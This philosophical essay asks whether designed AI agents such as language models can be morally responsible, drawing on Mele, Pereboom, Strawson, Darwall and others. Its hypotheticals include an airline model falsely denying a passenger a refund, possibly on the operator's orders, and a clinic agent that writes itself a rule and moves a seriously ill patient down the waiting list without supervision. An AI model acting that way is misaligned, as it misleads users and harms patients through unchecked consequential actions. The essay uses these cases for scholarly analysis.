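2. Someone whom others have manipulated into having certain values, which she can't give up, lacks this control, even if she now approves of them.
3. A designed agent has some values that its makers fixed and that it can't give up, so it resembles the manipulated person.
4. So a designed agent isn't responsible for acts that come from those values.

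The claim about manipulation relies on a story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants another Ann, so he hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann does, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she thinks about it. Mele believes Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, the difference must be in how they came to have their values.

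Beth lost values she already had, whereas a new robot has none to lose. To cover this possibility, Mele imagines a devil who creates a person with certain values already in place. Mele calls a value compelled if the person can't get rid of it or seriously weaken it, and didn't arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position as the person the devil creates. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who takes over his father's values, kills for a living, grows sick of it and becomes a peace activist. They doubt a robot could change itself so thoroughly.

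They also deny that machine learning solves the problem. A robot that learns still needs a goal, such as a reward function, a formula that scores its performance. Without a goal, it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. Engineers choose the formula and the robot can't drop it, so whatever the robot learns derives from a compelled value.

This argument is less convincing for a language model than for the robots it was made about. Developers use a reward function to adjust the model during training, but the released model needn't contain that function or pursue a high score. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits may go on sitting at the kerb long after it has stopped expecting one. The model may still have dispositions that it can't give up, but this doesn't follow from the way training works. Somebody would have to show it by trying to change them, for instance by argument.

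Human values also raise a difficulty for Hakli and Mäkelä. Most parents couldn't stop caring about their children if they tried, and they didn't choose to be that way. If a mother lies to the police to protect her son, people still consider the lie hers, even though she can't help loving him. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that her love came from evolution, which isn't an agent, because they accept that a compelled value needn't come from an agent. They could say that she has other values to weigh against her love. But a robot might also have conflicting values, and then its responsibility would depend on how much choice they left it, not on whether somebody had built it.

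Hakli and Mäkelä offer their argument as support for the common intuition that robots aren't responsible in the way human beings are, but they say they haven't settled whether robots could be.

### Ernie and Plum

Beth is an adult when the dean manipulates her. Philosophers have also imagined people designed from the start, which is closer to what happens to a machine.

In Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so she can work out what any arrangement of atoms will lead to. She assembles a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will become a man, Ernie, who will think carefully, decide to bring about the event and do so. Ernie has excellent self-control, and nobody interferes with him after his conception. Many people feel that he isn't responsible, because Diana settled what he would do before he was born.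 But in a deterministic universe the past and the laws of nature also settled what Ernie's neighbours would do, and it is hard to see why it should matter that nobody planned their actions.

Derk Pereboom gets from manipulation to ordinary life more gradually. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's reasoning directly, at the time.
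2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community trained him to reason like that when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but he lives in a deterministic world.

In all four cases Plum can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him to kill. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to change that. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that responsibility is therefore incompatible with determinism.

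If Pereboom is right, being designed doesn't set machines apart, because in a deterministic world people would be excused too. Someone who wants to blame people but not machines has to find a difference somewhere between the second case and the fourth. A language model seems to belong between the second and third cases. Its developers alter the numbers inside it directly, as the neuroscientists alter Plum, but by giving it examples and rewarding some of its answers, as a strict family might.

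Compatibilists can answer such stories with what Michael McKenna named the hard-line and soft-line replies. The hard-line reply is that the manipulated person is responsible after all. Harry Frankfurt took this view because he thought responsibility depends on what sort of person someone is, not on how she became that way. The soft-line reply is that the manipulated person isn't responsible, but that something in his history distinguishes him from the rest of us. The design argument depends on a soft-line reply that excuses machines as well as Beth.

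Benjamin Matheson (2012), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines*, thinks such stories seem convincing because the word "programming" covers two things. Bert is strongly programmed to be selfish. Whenever he is about to have an unselfish thought, the programming stops him. Cathy is weakly programmed. Her programmers arranged her brain early in life to resemble the early brain of someone who grew up selfish, and then left her alone. She took part in becoming selfish, and kinder company might have changed her. Matheson says that Bert isn't responsible because the programming overrides him, whereas Cathy's programming doesn't override her but gave her the character she started with. An android programmed the way Cathy was could therefore be responsible.

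Matheson suspects that people who would still excuse Cathy tacitly assume she has a soul that the programming suppressed. This seems hasty. Someone could excuse her simply because other people chose her selfishness for their own purposes, and that requires no belief in souls. But his distinction is useful for language models. Some developers run a separate filter that blocks or replaces certain answers before the user sees them. If the filter replaces a model's honest answer with a false one, the model is in Bert's position, and the false answer isn't its act. Ordinary training is more like what happened to Cathy.

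### Making the mechanism one's own

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an act, which they call its mechanism, respond to reasons and be the agent's own.

Responding to reasons involves recognising them and reacting to them, and Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising than for reacting. A gambler who sees that a £500 loss is a reason to stay at home should also see that a £5,000 loss is one. If he doesn't, he hardly understands what is bad about losing money. He needn't act on such reasons often. It is enough that, in some possible situation, the same mechanism would lead him to stay at home because he had a good reason to. Weak-willed people who see clearly what they should do, but usually don't do it, can therefore still count as responsive to reasons.

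An agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see her choices as having effects in the world, accept that other people can fairly resent or praise her for what she does, and believe both on the basis of evidence. Children normally learn to take responsibility because adults treat them as though they were already partly responsible. A girl whose parents are cross with her for breaking a cup learns that she broke it and that they have some reason to mind.

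The evidence requirement guards against a clever manipulator. The dean's brainwashers could give Beth both a new love of work and the belief that she is a fair target for praise and blame, but she wouldn't have based that belief on anything she had learned about herself.

A language model will readily write that it takes full responsibility for an error. Since it learned from text in which people say such things, and its developers may have rewarded it for saying them, its words could be like the belief the brainwashers implanted. An investigator could test this by showing the model two sets of logs, one in which it deleted the files and one in which a technician did. If it apologises equally in both cases, its apology doesn't rest on evidence. Apologising only for what it did would meet one small part of the requirement. This would not satisfy Keshet, who denies that language models own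 what they say as commitments, because a program could keep track of who did what without regarding any of it as its own doing.

Fischer thinks history matters, but he doesn't think being designed excuses anyone. Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), explains that Fischer excuses Plum in the first case, where the mechanism isn't Plum's own, but not in the second. There, neuroscientists gave Plum his way of reasoning at the beginning of his life, and Fischer still considers it Plum's own. Mele thinks compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible too.

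That is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who took their account of manipulation from Mele. But Mele's position is consistent. The devil's creature can't give up its values, while Ernie has as much self-control as anyone could want and could presumably revise his. If that is the difference, an agent's ability to revise the values it was given matters more than the fact that somebody made it.

### Can a designed agent be responsible on any theory?

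In his thesis, Gudmunsen came close to agreeing with the design argument. He borrowed the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. Of an act's many causes, the causal source is roughly the one whose presence or absence most reliably matches whether the act happens across a range of circumstances. When you walk home from work, the causal source is normally your decision, since you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the causal source is the kidnapper.

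Under Gudmunsen's condition, an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of what it does. He limits the condition to other agents' actions because of an example by Hannah Tierney and David Glick, in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The driver would be responsible for the crash even if the pothole turned out to be its causal source.

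On this view, parents don't take away their child's autonomy by conceiving her, because they don't select her genes. Designers, however, choose and adjust their product's features to get the result they want. Someone designing a golf ball for the moon, for example, would allow for the low gravity. Gudmunsen concluded in 2023 that every existing designed system failed his condition, including those produced by ordinary machine learning. He thought artificial agents were more likely to be autonomous if they evolved.

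This has the odd consequence that a language model might be autonomous when it lies but not when it tells the truth. If its developers test and retrain it until it is honest, their actions may well be the causal source of its honesty. Their actions are a less plausible source of its lies, because they didn't want it to lie and would have trained the lying out of it if they had noticed. People could then blame the model for its vices but not praise it for its virtues. Gudmunsen could reply that the developers' choices also explain the lies, since different training would have prevented them. But the same is true of parents' choices, and he doesn't want to say that those undermine a child's autonomy.

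Gudmunsen has since become more permissive. In 2025 he argued that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although a responsible agent would be much harder to design on some theories than on others.

The theories discussed here mostly support his view. Frankfurt's is the least demanding, because the agent needs only the right relation between its desires and its deeper commitments, however it got them. For Fischer and Ravizza, the designers would have to build an agent that could come to see itself as responsible through experience, rather than simply install that belief. On Mele's account of compulsion, the designers would have to leave the agent able to give up the values they started it with. On the causal-source view, they would have to leave much of its character to influences that nobody controlled. Pereboom doesn't think that people are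 responsible in a deterministic world, but he gives no reason to treat designed agents worse than anyone else.

So being designed doesn't seem to rule out responsibility by itself. Someone could accept this and still think that no present system is responsible. It is also compatible with theories on which responsibility requires consciousness. On those theories, a machine without experiences isn't responsible, whether or not someone designed it.

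### Why design might excuse a machine but not a company

Companies also have founders who decide their purpose. Simon Courtenage argues that being designed excuses machines, but not companies or other collectives, from responsibility.

Courtenage distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling how she chooses. Suppose X wants Y to harm Z. If X secretly blocks every option that would spare Z, Y can still be responsible for the harm she chooses, because she may have wanted to do it anyway. If X instead alters Y's mind so that she can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z, Y isn't responsible. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like altering Y's mind, because the designer gives the machine both its goal and its way of pursuing that goal.

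Founders shape a company the way developers shape a machine, but the company's members have minds that the founders didn't design. If the directors come to care about pollution, they can rewrite the company's policies. A machine's users and developers can change it too, but they aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't make the machine free. Rewriting its own program doesn't make it free either, because it can only choose what to change by the standards it already has.

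The last step would also count against people. A woman who rejects her strict upbringing judges it by standards she partly got from that upbringing. Courtenage could reply that she got other standards from books and from friends her parents didn't choose. But a language model also learned from an enormous amount of text that its developers didn't write and mostly never read, so it isn't clear that their design controls it completely. In *The holy will of ethical machines*, Alejandro Rosas (2012) similarly argues that people choose their goals from possibilities they didn't determine themselves, and he thinks it matters only that they have several to choose from.

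Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. He doesn't say how weak the design has to be and admits that the dividing line is unclear.

This concession may matter more for language models than the rest of his argument. He contrasts the robot with a face-recognition program, which can't stop classifying faces out of disapproval of the method. A language model can object to a task and sometimes refuse to do it. Its developers may have trained it to refuse, but they can't have anticipated every request, so it has to work out which ones their training covers. Its design therefore controls its behavior less than the face-recognition program's does, though nobody has shown that the control is weak enough for its acts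 to count as its own.

### Where a language model's conduct comes from

In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published Claude's constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. Claude is supposed to be more honest than many people are, and not tell even white lies. It should generally follow the instructions of operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, as an employee would follow a reasonable employer's, but an operator may not turn it against the basic interests of the people it is talking to.

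Anthropic hopes that Claude's conduct can be its own in the sense of coherently expressing values Claude endorses, and says that everyone's character comes from somewhere. This is close to Frankfurt's view. Hakli and Mäkelä would answer that Beth endorses her values too. Anthropic partly anticipates this objection. It acknowledges that training Claude on the document influences whether Claude agrees with it, so it doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right.

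A developer's specification is only one source of what a model does. Imagine that an airline uses a model with a similar specification to deal with refunds, and that it wrongly tells a passenger that she isn't entitled to one. It could have done this for at least three reasons:

- **The developer's specification.** The developer trained the model to keep its answers short, and it left out the rule that would have got her the money.
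- **An unintended effect of training.** The passenger mentioned that she had just seen a horrible accident, and this made the model harsher, although nobody wanted it to.
- **The operator's instructions.** The airline told the model to say that no ticket was refundable.

The unintended effect is plausible. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which negative but irrelevant material made models choose less moral actions and disapprove more of what other people did. One suggested explanation is that the models' training text contains few examples of people behaving well in bad circumstances. The paper recommends holding designers, developers and users responsible instead of the models.

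That may be good practical advice, but the effect doesn't show that the harsh answer wasn't the model's own. According to the distractor study, psychologists have found that trivial features of a situation also influence people's moral judgments. We may blame a clerk less for being short with us after a bad morning, but we still think he was the one who was short with us. A better reason for excusing the model is that it can't learn from one passenger how to treat the next if its settings are fixed and it keeps no memory of earlier conversations, whereas the clerk can notice that bad mornings make him curt and learn to restrain himself.

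A trait also isn't part of a model's true self just because the developer didn't intend it. Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that its training is imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match the description there. It also says that leaving an attitude to the training data doesn't automatically make the result more up to Claude, and that the company is responsible for choosing not to intervene. This seems right, since a father who never mentions honesty to his son doesn't give him more control over whether he grows up honest.

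When the false answer comes from the airline's instructions, the airline is plainly to blame. But if an airline tells a human clerk to lie, we can also blame the clerk for complying. Whether the model is in the clerk's position depends on whether it had values of its own that could have led it to refuse. If it refuses similar orders in most other cases and gives sensible reasons, complying with this one looks more like a lapse. If it would repeat anything an operator told it to, the lie expresses the airline's values and hardly any of the model's own.

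### Which thing acted?

So far this report has used "the model" as shorthand for whatever performed the act. When a person acts, there is usually one obvious candidate, but an artificial agent has several parts, which can be separated from one another.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to manage its waiting list. The agent consists of a language model, the clinic's instructions, software for changing appointments and a file of notes that it keeps between sessions. On Monday a receptionist grumbles to it about people who don't turn up, and it writes in the file that anyone who misses an appointment should go to the back of the list. On Thursday a new session begins, with a new copy of the model that has no record of Monday except the file. It reads the note and moves a man to the back of the list because he missed a scan. He was in intensive care at the time, and the delay lets his cancer spread.

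One candidate for the agent is the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced. They last from one session to the next and incline the model to trust an old note instead of asking why a patient was absent. But the same weights may be running waiting lists in a hundred other clinics without hurting anybody. If the fault lies in the weights, those clinics have the same faulty agent and have just been lucky. The complaint should then go to the developer, who can change the weights for everyone.

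Another candidate for the agent is the running copy. Thursday's copy moved the man's appointment, but it was following a note that Monday's copy had written. They are like two nurses on different shifts, the second of whom follows the first one's bad instructions. We might blame the first nurse for writing them and the second for not checking them, but neither did the whole thing. Unlike the nurses, both copies stopped running when their sessions ended, so if the copy is the agent, the ones that did wrong are gone by the time anyone complains.

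The man's wife would probably blame the character the model presents, the friendly, named assistant that rang her about the appointment. But the clinic could have the same weights present a different character, and the developer could give the old character to a new model. If the character is the agent, the new model takes on the blame for something its weights had no part in.

Finally, the agent might be the whole system. This is closest to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by the mechanism that actually produced the act, since the man would have kept his place without the note, or without the system's power to change the list unsupervised. But the clinic assembled the system and decided that no doctor needed to approve its changes, so treating the system as the agent directs attention to the clinic, whereas treating the weights as the agent directs it to the developer. Treating the system as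 the agent also makes it hard to say how long the agent lasts, because anyone who edits the notes changes part of it.

An investigator can find out how much each part contributed by changing one at a time. She could rerun Thursday's session without the note, then with the note but using several other models. If all the models move the man to the back of the list, the note and the lack of supervision matter more, and the clinic has most to explain. If the others check why he was absent and only this one doesn't, the developer has more to explain.

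This shows her what caused the harm, but not whose values the act expressed. A notes file has no values. If anything here does, it is most likely the weights as they behave when presenting that character, because their dispositions last and show up in many situations. So she should also check whether this model disregards patients' reasons in other settings, with other notes and other instructions. If it does, its treatment of the man may be its own. If it is normally careful and went wrong only because of the notes, blaming it would be like blaming the night nurse for what the day nurse wrote.

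## Judging whether a community can address the agent

Suppose an investigator finds that the clinic's agent disregards patients' reasons wherever it works, and that moving the man in intensive care to the back of the waiting list was therefore its own act. His wife rings the clinic, gets the same friendly assistant and tells it what it did to him. She may be demanding an answer from something that can understand the demand, as she would with a careless receptionist. Or she may be like a driver shouting at a car that won't start. To tell which, we need to know what blaming involves and what something must be like for blaming it to make sense.

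### Resentment and the two stances

P. F. Strawson gave his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" in 1962, when philosophers were arguing over whether anyone could deserve blame if every act had prior causes. He proposed looking at what people do when they hold each other responsible. If a stranger treads on your hand, it may hurt as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will probably resent him only if he meant it contemptuously, because resentment is a reaction to the attitude his conduct shows towards you. An onlooker may feel indignant on your behalf, and the stranger may later feel guilty. Strawson thought these reactions are connected, and that someone who made demands on other people only for his own sake, and none on himself, would be a kind of moral solipsist.

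Taking the participant stance means being ready to react in these ways. If the stranger has an excuse, such as that somebody pushed him, you still take that stance towards him. If he is exempt, because he was acting under hypnosis or is a small child, you will probably take the objective stance instead, for the moment or for years. The objective stance allows some emotions, so a nurse can fear, pity or love a patient with severe dementia. But Strawson wrote that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". People also take the objective stance towards competent adults, often to escape the strain of dealing with them. A shop manager may stop arguing with a furious customer and think only about how to get him out of the door. Strawson thought nobody could take this stance towards everyone all the time, and that a general theory about causes gave us no good reason to try.

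People normally take the objective stance towards software. Engineers monitor, restrict and retrain an agent that misbehaves, without treating it as answerable. The participant stance would make sense only if the agent's conduct showed something like good will, ill will or indifference. Causing harm isn't enough, since a falling branch can break a hand. A user's success in arguing a chatbot out of a refusal isn't clearly enough either, since she may only have found wording that changes its output. Strawson said little about what a being must be like for us to reason with it, but three later philosophers were more exact.

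### Expectations, demands and conversations

R. Jay Wallace, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), explains blame in terms of expectations. To hold someone to an expectation is to be disposed to feel resentment, indignation or guilt when she breaches it, or at least to believe that such a feeling would be appropriate. A tired teacher who catches a pupil cheating may feel nothing, but she still holds him to the rule if she believes indignation would be appropriate. Wallace argues that it is fair to hold someone to moral expectations only if she can grasp and apply moral reasons and govern her conduct by them.

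Wallace's conditions, grasping reasons and controlling one's conduct, don't mention feeling, so a machine might be able to meet them. There is better evidence that language models can grasp reasons than that they can control their conduct. Wallace requires only a general ability, so occasional lapses don't rule it out. A man who snaps at his children when he is exhausted can usually control his temper. It is harder to credit a model with that kind of control if paraphrasing a prompt can reverse what it does.

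In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You might point out that you are in pain and that he is well placed to end it. Anyone could give him that reason, and it would be equally good if someone else were causing the pain. Or you might tell him to get off because he has no right to be there. This reason depends on your authority to make the claim and on his being answerable to you. Darwall argues that making such a demand, rather than just using words to get him to move, presupposes that he can recognise your authority, let it guide him, and make the same demand of himself.

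On Darwall's view, then, a machine's obedience is weak evidence that a community can address it. Suppose the clinic's agent gets two equally angry messages, one from a patient who lost his place unfairly and one from a patient who wants to jump the queue. If it gives way to both, it is responding to anger. If it restores the first patient's place and tells the second why it won't move him up, it is at least separating a claim from pressure. A tougher test would be whether it then looks for other patients it has treated the same way and corrects those cases without a complaint. That would be some evidence that it makes the demand of itself.

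Michael McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), compares blame to a reply in a conversation. If Omar borrows his sister's car and returns it with an empty tank the night before her early shift, his act means roughly that her morning doesn't matter much to him. When she is curt with him at dinner, she is replying to that meaning. He can then apologise, explain that the petrol station was shut, or tell her not to fuss, and she will respond in turn. McKenna thinks that to be responsible, Omar must be able to foresee how others might interpret what he does, and that this takes much the same understanding as blaming somebody else. McKenna therefore holds that being responsible and holding others responsible depend on each other, and that neither is more basic.

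A language model can say everything Omar says. McKenna would also require it to act with an understanding of how others might interpret its conduct, and the conduct would have to express some regard or disregard for them. Otherwise its conduct would not have begun the moral conversation that its apology is supposed to continue. An investigator could look for evidence of this understanding in how the agent acts before anyone complains, for instance whether it warns a patient about a change that he could easily take as a slight.

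### Does blaming an agent make it blameworthy?

Strawson's lecture can be read in two ways, with very different results for machines. On the first reading, being responsible just means being someone towards whom the community takes the participant stance, so if people came to resent robots in earnest, that would make robots responsible. On the second, resentment responds to something in its target, much as fear responds to danger. A whole community could then be mistaken in resenting robots, just as a whole village can be mistaken in fearing a harmless spider.

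One objection to the reading that puts the practice first is that it is circular. It says that the responsible beings are those whom it is appropriate to resent, but resenting someone is presumably appropriate when she has done wrong and is responsible for it. A defender could drop the word "appropriate" and say that the responsible beings are those whom people actually resent. This removes the circle, but it implies that a community can never blame the wrong party.

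In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, tried a sow and her six piglets for killing a five-year-old boy. It condemned the sow to hang but did not convict the piglets. People had found them spattered with blood, but nobody could prove that they had taken part. Historians disagree about the purpose of such trials, and the court may have cared more about public order than about guilt. But suppose the villagers did blame the sow. If their practice made her responsible, then she was guilty, and pigs stopped being capable of murder when people stopped trying them. It is much more natural to say that the villagers were wrong about pigs. The court's care over the evidence against the piglets shows that a practice can be careful about who did what and still try the wrong kind of defendant.

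A defender of the practice can reply that blame is appropriate when people's own standards, consistently applied, would approve it, rather than whenever people do in fact blame. Villagers who would never have blamed a baby for a death, because a baby doesn't understand what it is doing, had the same reason not to blame the sow. By their own standards, then, they were wrong to blame it. On this view "appropriate" no longer just means "responsible", but fair by a standard that somebody can state.

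This reply seems right, but accepting it means accepting much of the other reading. The standard refers to what the defendant can understand, which a verdict can't change. A parliament can set the age of adulthood at eighteen or twenty-one, but it can't decide how old Tom is. Similarly, a community may help decide how much understanding and self-control someone needs before others may blame her, but whether a given machine has that much is a fact the community doesn't decide. Wallace's appeal to fairness fits this account well, as does Strawson's view that the practice as a whole needs no outside justification, since he left plenty of room for criticising particular judgments within it.

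### Whether a whole society could be mistaken

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, illustrates the same disagreement with a robot gardener. Its owner treats it badly, and it shows every outward sign of distress whenever its mowing or weeding is poor. A social relationist thinks the attitudes society develops towards robots will settle whether the gardener is really in distress and whether its owner may treat it this way, and that no further fact could make those attitudes correct or incorrect. A realist thinks society could be wrong, either by spending money to protect robots that don't suffer or by neglecting robots that do.

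Torrance is a realist about consciousness, and his best argument reverses the roles. He imagines future artificial agents holding a convention about whether humans are conscious. Some delegates maintain that there is no fact of the matter, only the attitudes that robot society happens to have. Torrance expects that nearly any human listening in would find this absurd, since she knows that she has experiences. By the same reasoning, we ought to be realists about whether artificial agents are conscious.

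His examples concern suffering, so they are about moral patients more than agents, but one can adapt the convention to blame. Suppose the delegates vote that humans can't understand a promise and therefore can't be at fault for breaking one. A human who had made great sacrifices to keep a promise, and could explain why, would have good grounds for telling them they were wrong.

Realism of this kind is more plausible about an agent's abilities than about how much ability blame requires. Two communities could know everything about how a robot works and behaves and still disagree about whether it grasps reasons well enough to be blamed, just as two countries can set different ages of criminal responsibility without either misunderstanding children. If every disagreement about machines were like that, the relationist would be right, but the case of the sow suggests that at least some are not.

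### Going by appearances

Torrance names Mark Coeckelbergh as one of the main relationists. Coeckelbergh's *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) starts from the fact that nobody can inspect another person's mind. Judges and juries decide whether a defendant acted freely by reconstructing the scene and imagining themselves in his place. In Coeckelbergh's view, they can judge only by appearances, yet their verdicts work well enough for society. He proposes that we treat robots the same way and ascribe responsibility to them to the extent that they appear to have the capacities we suppose humans to have, whatever is going on inside them. He calls this virtual responsibility and pairs it with virtual blame, which requires only that the robot appear unhappy about being blamed.

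This is less permissive than it sounds, because Coeckelbergh thinks some reconstructions are better than others, so people needn't accept their first impression. In 2009 he also thought that neither pets nor existing robots appeared to people as moral agents. Until one did, he wanted people to blame users and designers, who would have to show that they were not responsible. Conversational systems have improved a great deal since then, and an assistant that can discuss its own mistake in good English comes much closer to that appearance. The same argument might therefore lead to a different answer today.

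But a court treats appearances as evidence of the facts. If a DNA test clears a man who seemed guilty to everyone in the courtroom, the court concludes that he was innocent all along. Similarly, suppose two care robots apologise for an injury in exactly the same way, but one runs on its own software and a man in a back room controls the other. When the family learns about the man, they will redirect their anger to him. Coeckelbergh could reply that the robot now appears different to them. But if "appearance" includes everything that anyone could find out, his view hardly differs from the view that we judge the facts as best we can.

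This matters more for machines because, as Coeckelbergh stresses, designers choose how they appear. A company could make its agent look contrite so that customers will be angry with the agent. One way to test his view is to ask whether customers who discovered this would think they had been right to blame the agent until then. If they would say the company had fooled them, they don't think the appearance is enough to justify blame.

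### Tigard and Champagne

Daniel Tigard (2021) also begins with human responses, but says in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that his account relies less than Coeckelbergh's on how machines appear and more on human attitudes and interactions within the moral community. He builds on Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that these depend, respectively, on an agent's character, judgment about reasons, and regard for others. A machine with only one of these features could be responsible only in the corresponding sense. For example, a machine with no regard for others might still explain why it recommended a drug, and a doctor could challenge its judgment without resenting it.

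Marc Champagne replied the same year, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, that a new label is no substitute for an argument. He thought artificial moral responsibility might not be a kind of responsibility, just as a faked experience is not a kind of experience. In his view, we must settle what robots are before we may treat them like people.

Champagne has a point about labels. Tigard concedes in a note that his mechanisms for holding diverse things responsible depart from the robust responsibility that people ascribe to each other, and it may be unclear how much of that responsibility is left. A hospital that "holds a system responsible" by correcting it until its error rate falls is treating it like a badly calibrated scale. But Champagne is too strict about which questions must be settled first. People have held each other responsible for thousands of years without settling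 what a self is or whether determinism is true, which was Strawson's main point against both sides of the older debate.

Who is right in this exchange depends on whether a machine can really have one of Shoemaker's features without the others. Tigard is wrong if the features are inseparable, as Smith's view implies, or if the machine only imitates the one it is supposed to have. Both possibilities can be investigated. For example, an agent isn't even answerable if its explanations regularly cite considerations that made no difference to what it did.

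### Robots that keep the rules

Dane Gogoshin goes much further than Tigard and argues that some robots would be full members of the moral community:

1. A responsible agent is one that is a fitting target of our practices of praise and blame.
2. These practices can detect and shape only behaviour, because nobody can observe another agent's reasons.
3. So what makes someone a fitting target is the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require.
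4. A robot that reliably followed moral rules would have this capacity.
5. Responsible agents are members of the moral community, so such a robot would be a member.

Gogoshin supports the claim about behaviour with the example of a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise was wrong whether or not anybody resented it, so the resentment isn't why he should have kept it. The resentment does sting, though, and he will want to avoid it next time. On this account, people condition one another from childhood, with little control over whether they teach "keep your promises" or "don't get caught". We also seldom ask people why they did the right thing. If someone is helpful only because her boss is watching, we generally thank her anyway. Gogoshin describes this as a way of programming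 each other, and concludes that it would be odd to exclude robots for having been programmed.

This view has some merit, especially as a description of how small children learn. But as an account of adult blame, it leaves out Strawson's starting point, which is that people resent the contemptuous stamp and not the accident, even though the movement and the result can be the same. Gogoshin replies that motives matter mainly when we decide on a punishment, and that people's reports of their motives are unreliable. But an excuse often cancels resentment altogether, long before anyone thinks about punishing. If the man at the bar turns out to have had a stroke there, his friend will be ashamed of having been angry. And although we have to infer motives from behaviour, we can still care about the motives themselves, just as a doctor who infers an infection from a fever cares about the infection.

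The view has a second awkward result, which Gogoshin accepts. If responsibility is the capacity to comply reliably, adults who constantly break moral norms lack that capacity and aren't responsible. A swindler who has cheated pensioners for thirty years would then not be responsible, while a robot that has never broken a norm would be. Most people would hold the swindler responsible because he understood exactly what he was doing. Gogoshin could reply that the swindler was able to comply and chose not to. But then the ability to comply has to be something other than a record of compliance, and that ability is hard to explain without mentioning what the swindler understood.

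An experiment could test Gogoshin's second premise by keeping the behaviour and the harm fixed and varying only the intention that people believe was behind the behaviour. If their blame stayed the same, the premise would gain a lot of support. If it changed, their blame would depend on their beliefs about the agent's mind, which can be wrong.

### Whether address needs feeling

Gogoshin grants that even a well-behaved robot couldn't feel guilty, and that nobody could forgive it. Dina Babushkina had argued that meaningful accountability is impossible without the right "psychological machinery", and that blaming robots would make them scapegoats. The robot would lack an ability that Coleen Macnamara, whom Gogoshin quotes, requires of a proper recipient of blame. It couldn't give blame uptake, which means feeling guilt and expressing it by making amends.

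Gogoshin answers that many people can't give uptake either, for instance because of addiction, mental illness or extreme hardship, and that nobody expels them from the moral community. Gogoshin proposes that society set up other institutions to stand in for these people and look after those they have wronged, and says the same institutions could be used for robots. The proposal is humane and may be sensible policy, but it doesn't answer the objection, because we often do stop blaming people in that condition, at least for a time. They remain members of the community because they are moral patients, and Gogoshin doesn't claim that robots are.

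A better answer would separate the parts of guilt. A woman who feels guilty about having read her friend's letters recognises that she did it, accepts that her friend has a fair complaint, wants to put things right and becomes more careful, and she also feels terrible. If Semler is right that beliefs and desires don't require experience, a machine without consciousness might do all of this except feel terrible. The question is then whether the other parts are enough to make it a fitting target of blame.

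A man whose medication has flattened his emotions might calmly tell his neighbour that he was wrong to poison her tree, pay for a new one and never do anything like it again. She may feel cheated of some remorse, but she would hardly conclude that she had been talking to nobody. He has felt guilty in the past and can still feel other things, so he is weak evidence about a machine that has never felt anything. But someone who objects on those grounds must still explain what those other feelings contribute to his grasp of the complaint. The objection would be much stronger if people who lost the capacity for guilt also lost the ability to tell a fair complaint from an unfair one.

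Whether a machine could have reactive attitudes of its own matters on Darwall's and McKenna's accounts, because both hold that a being we can address could also address us. Suppose a user lies to the clinic's agent to get another patient's records. The agent finds out, asks him to explain himself, trusts him less afterwards and becomes less guarded when he apologises. The agent may resent him, if resentment is a judgment that someone showed ill will together with a readiness to treat him accordingly. But if resentment is essentially a feeling, only a conscious agent can have it. Either way, indignation on the patient's behalf looks easier for a machine than resentment on its own behalf, since indignation doesn't require that the machine itself was injured. A machine capable only of indignation would make demands on behalf of others but not itself, the reverse of Strawson's moral solipsist.

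### Deciding how to include machines

After reviewing this sort of dispute, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* that the debate about the conditions for moral agency has become confused, because writers use the same words for different things, and that it gives little help to people who have to make decisions. They recommend that philosophers instead ask how, and how far, people ought to include artificial entities in practices that normally assume a moral agent, such as ascribing responsibility.

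The review supports part of the complaint. Behdadi and Munthe describe Johansson's way around the dispute over consciousness, which is to treat a machine with all the right outward features as if it were an agent, whatever it is really like. They note that someone could adopt this policy and still keep the traditional concept of agency, so much of the quarrel makes no difference to what anyone should do.

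The proposal is most useful when it makes people divide accountability into separate activities. A hospital reviewing an accident could require an agent to report what it did and why, to help prevent another accident. The hospital could also let families question the agent directly, or refuse to, depending on whether this would comfort or insult them. Neither decision commits the hospital to saying the agent deserves blame.

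They also suggest that, given the uncertainty, it is better to treat some things as moral agents that aren't than to exclude some that are. The parallel principle is attractive for suffering, where a mistake means wasted kindness. But wrongly holding a machine answerable can draw attention away from a negligent company, and hanging the sow at Savigny did not make the streets safer for the boy's family. So a precautionary policy might well invite a machine to explain its actions long before it permits people to blame the machine.

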